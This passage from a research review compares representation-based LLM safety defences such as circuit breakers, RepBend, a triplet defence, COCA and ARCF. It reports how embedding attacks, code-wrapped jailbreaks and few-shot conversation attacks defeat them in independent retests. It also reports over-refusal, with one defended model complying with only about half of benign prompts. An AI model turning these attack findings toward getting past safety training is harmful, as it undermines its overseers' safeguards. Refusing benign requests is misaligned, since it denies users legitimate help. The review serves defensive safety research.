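Khanna, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *AdversariaL attacK sAfety aLIgnment*, also train to separate safe text from both unsafe text and jailbreaks, using a margin on Euclidean distance. Their method, GRACE, first takes a weighted average of each text's vectors from all layers. At this stage, training adjusts only the weights in the average and leaves the language model frozen. A wider gap can therefore come from giving more weight to layers where the groups were already far apart.

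This gap is easy to find because topic and style alone could separate the examples. The safe ones come from a collection of exam questions, the unsafe ones from a collection of toxic text, and the jailbreaks from Khanna and colleagues' own benchmark. The full method also trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Khanna and colleagues report that the full method lowered attack success by 35% to 39% on their benchmark.

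### Retests by other groups

Circuit breakers and RepBend both did much worse under embedding attacks when other researchers tested them. All figures below are for Llama 3 8B and use the HarmBench judge.

| Test | Circuit breakers | RepBend |
|---|---|---|
| By the method's own developers | 9.6% | 3.3% |
| By RepBend's developers | about 24% | – |
| By the triplet defence's developers, average of six settings | 38.7% | 24.5% |
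| By the triplet defence's developers, worst of six settings | 90.2% | 73.2% |

Some of the increase may come from how the outputs were judged. Zou and colleagues checked the judge's verdicts by hand, which may have removed some nonsense that the judge had marked as harmful. Most of the rest probably comes from a better search and more attempts. If six independent attempts each had a 38.7% chance of success, at least one would succeed in about 95% of cases, close to the 90.2% observed.

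No single setting was the most damaging to every defence. By the StrongREJECT judge, one setting succeeded on 20% of behaviours against RepBend and 2% against circuit breakers, while another succeeded on 2% against RepBend and 12% against circuit breakers. The ranking of the two defences therefore depends on which of these settings is used. Simko and colleagues also cite an earlier retest by Schwinn and Geisler, who found circuit breakers less effective against embedding attacks.

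In these studies, only the triplet defence's own developers tested it, and the record of the other two defences suggests caution about its low attack success rates. Simko and colleagues themselves say that attacks using more settings and more attempts could have high success rates.

Circuit breakers held up better against ready-made jailbreak prompts. *Does Representation Intervention Really Identify Desired Concepts and Elicit Alignment?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested them on Llama 3.1 8B with six kinds of jailbreak. The jailbreaks succeeded 7.8% of the time on average, but one kind, which hides the request in computer code, succeeded 40% of the time. Many of the failed attacks produced garbled text. Yang and colleagues found repeated words or malformed output in 14.5% of answers to plain illegal requests, and in 24.5% to 100% of answers to jailbreaks, depending on the kind.

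Garbled output is acceptable only if the request was harmful. When Yousefpour and colleagues tested the public circuit-breaker model on benign prompts that resemble jailbreaks, it complied with 52.4% of them, compared with 92.0% for the original model. A version they trained complied with 89.2%, so the drop in compliance doesn't depend on the loss alone, and the training data and settings matter a great deal.

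### Reworded prompts and general ability

A defence trained mostly on ordinary English might not move the vectors for other forms of the same request. Simko and colleagues took 159 harmful behaviours and made ten variants of each, five with random capital letters and five translated into French, German, Spanish, Chinese and Ukrainian. They divided the distance each defence moved a variant's vector by the distance it moved the plain version's vector, and kept the smallest ratio for each behaviour. A ratio of 1 means that the defence moved even the least affected variant as far as the plain version, and 0 means that it didn't move that variant at all.

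| Defence | Euclidean distance | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| RepBend | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Triplet | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Triplet with adversarial examples | 0.80 | 0.70 |

The triplet defence generalised to the variants better than circuit breakers did. Its advantage over RepBend is clear in Euclidean distance but very small in angle, as one might expect, since its loss uses an almost entirely Euclidean margin.

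The ratio is a limited measure of robustness. It shows how far a vector moved but not whether its new position is safe, and nobody searched for the variants that would move least. RepBend also has better ratios than circuit breakers, yet the embedding attack got more harmful answers from RepBend, according to the StrongREJECT judge.

The triplet defence did little damage to general ability. On tests of knowledge, reasoning and school mathematics, neither version scored more than two percentage points below the original Llama model, and both did better on some tests. RepBend lowered accuracy on the mathematics problems from 75% to 49%, and the score for truthful written answers from 46% to 2%. In one example, the RepBend model began a correct calculation and then produced meaningless syllables. Yousefpour and colleagues had reported a much smaller loss, with the average score over eight tests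 falling from 67.1% to 65.9%. The same retest found almost no loss of mathematical ability for RepBend on Mistral, so the damage seems to depend on the model.

The ability tests that Simko and colleagues used contain no harmless questions on sensitive subjects, and their benign training data were general conversations about topics such as history and technology. The triplet defence could therefore have the same problem that Lu and colleagues found in circuit breakers, and the published results wouldn't show it.

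Fine-tuning can also reverse this kind of training. Yousefpour and colleagues found that a model trained with RepBend relearns harmful behaviour when fine-tuned on unsafe data, so the method offers little protection for a model whose weights are public.

### Making harmfulness linear

Yang and colleagues try to change the shape of the boundary rather than the width of the gap. They observed that the boundary between jailbreaks and benign prompts seemed curved in Llama's middle layers. Their method, COCA ("concept concentration"), aims to gather the information about harm into a linear subspace, where a flat boundary could separate harmful prompts from benign ones.

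For COCA, Yang and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the answers to 10,000 illegal requests so that each one starts with reasoning about the request, then names any unsafe concepts, and then gives a refusal. They fine-tuned models on these answers and 60,000 helpful ones, with no loss on activations.

They offer two theoretical arguments, and both have problems. One is a theorem that erasing the whole representation distorts it less than any other way of removing all information about harm. The theorem is false as stated. Suppose a representation has two unrelated entries, one for harm and one for topic. Replacing the first with its average removes all information about harm and keeps the topic, with less distortion than erasing both. The proof wrongly assumes that anything independent of the harm label must be constant once the label is known.

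The other argument is about training a model to identify harm while it answers. It shows, with some approximations, that the covariance between the representation and the harm label lies along a single direction. Covariance captures only linear relationships, so information about harm could remain in a nonlinear pattern elsewhere. The direct evidence that this information is concentrated is a set of two-dimensional plots in which harmful and helpful prompts look more clearly separated after training.

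The method did reduce jailbreaks. Yang and colleagues first used LoFiT, which fine-tunes a model by adding small learned vectors to its activations. On Llama 3.1 8B, the six kinds of jailbreak succeeded 44.9% of the time on average after training on ordinary refusals, and 10.4% after training on the rewritten answers. The average was 7.8% with circuit breakers alone and 7.0% with circuit breakers and the rewritten answers combined.

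When Yang and colleagues replaced the specific concepts in the training answers with one fixed phrase, the success rate of every kind of jailbreak rose by 3.5 to 36 percentage points. So the content of the reasoning matters. It may help because the model writes out what is wrong with a request before answering, regardless of how training changes the geometry of its activations. All the jailbreaks were black-box attacks, and none searched for a way around the new boundary.

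### Measuring the gap during an attack

*Alignment of LRMs via Counter-Aligned Few-Shot Conversation Exposure* (2026) measures separation on attacked prompts before and after safety training. The attack places example conversations in the prompt. In the original model, probes distinguished harmful from benign prompts almost perfectly in nearly every layer when there was no attack. Under attack, the same probes classified almost all the harmful prompts as benign in most of the later layers.

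The paper's training method, ARCF, partly restored the separation on attacked prompts and left the near-perfect separation on ordinary prompts unchanged, so a test without the attack would have shown almost no difference between the two models. The probes stayed fixed throughout, so these results cover only the attack the researchers chose. An attacker who also tried to evade the probes might undo some of the recovery.
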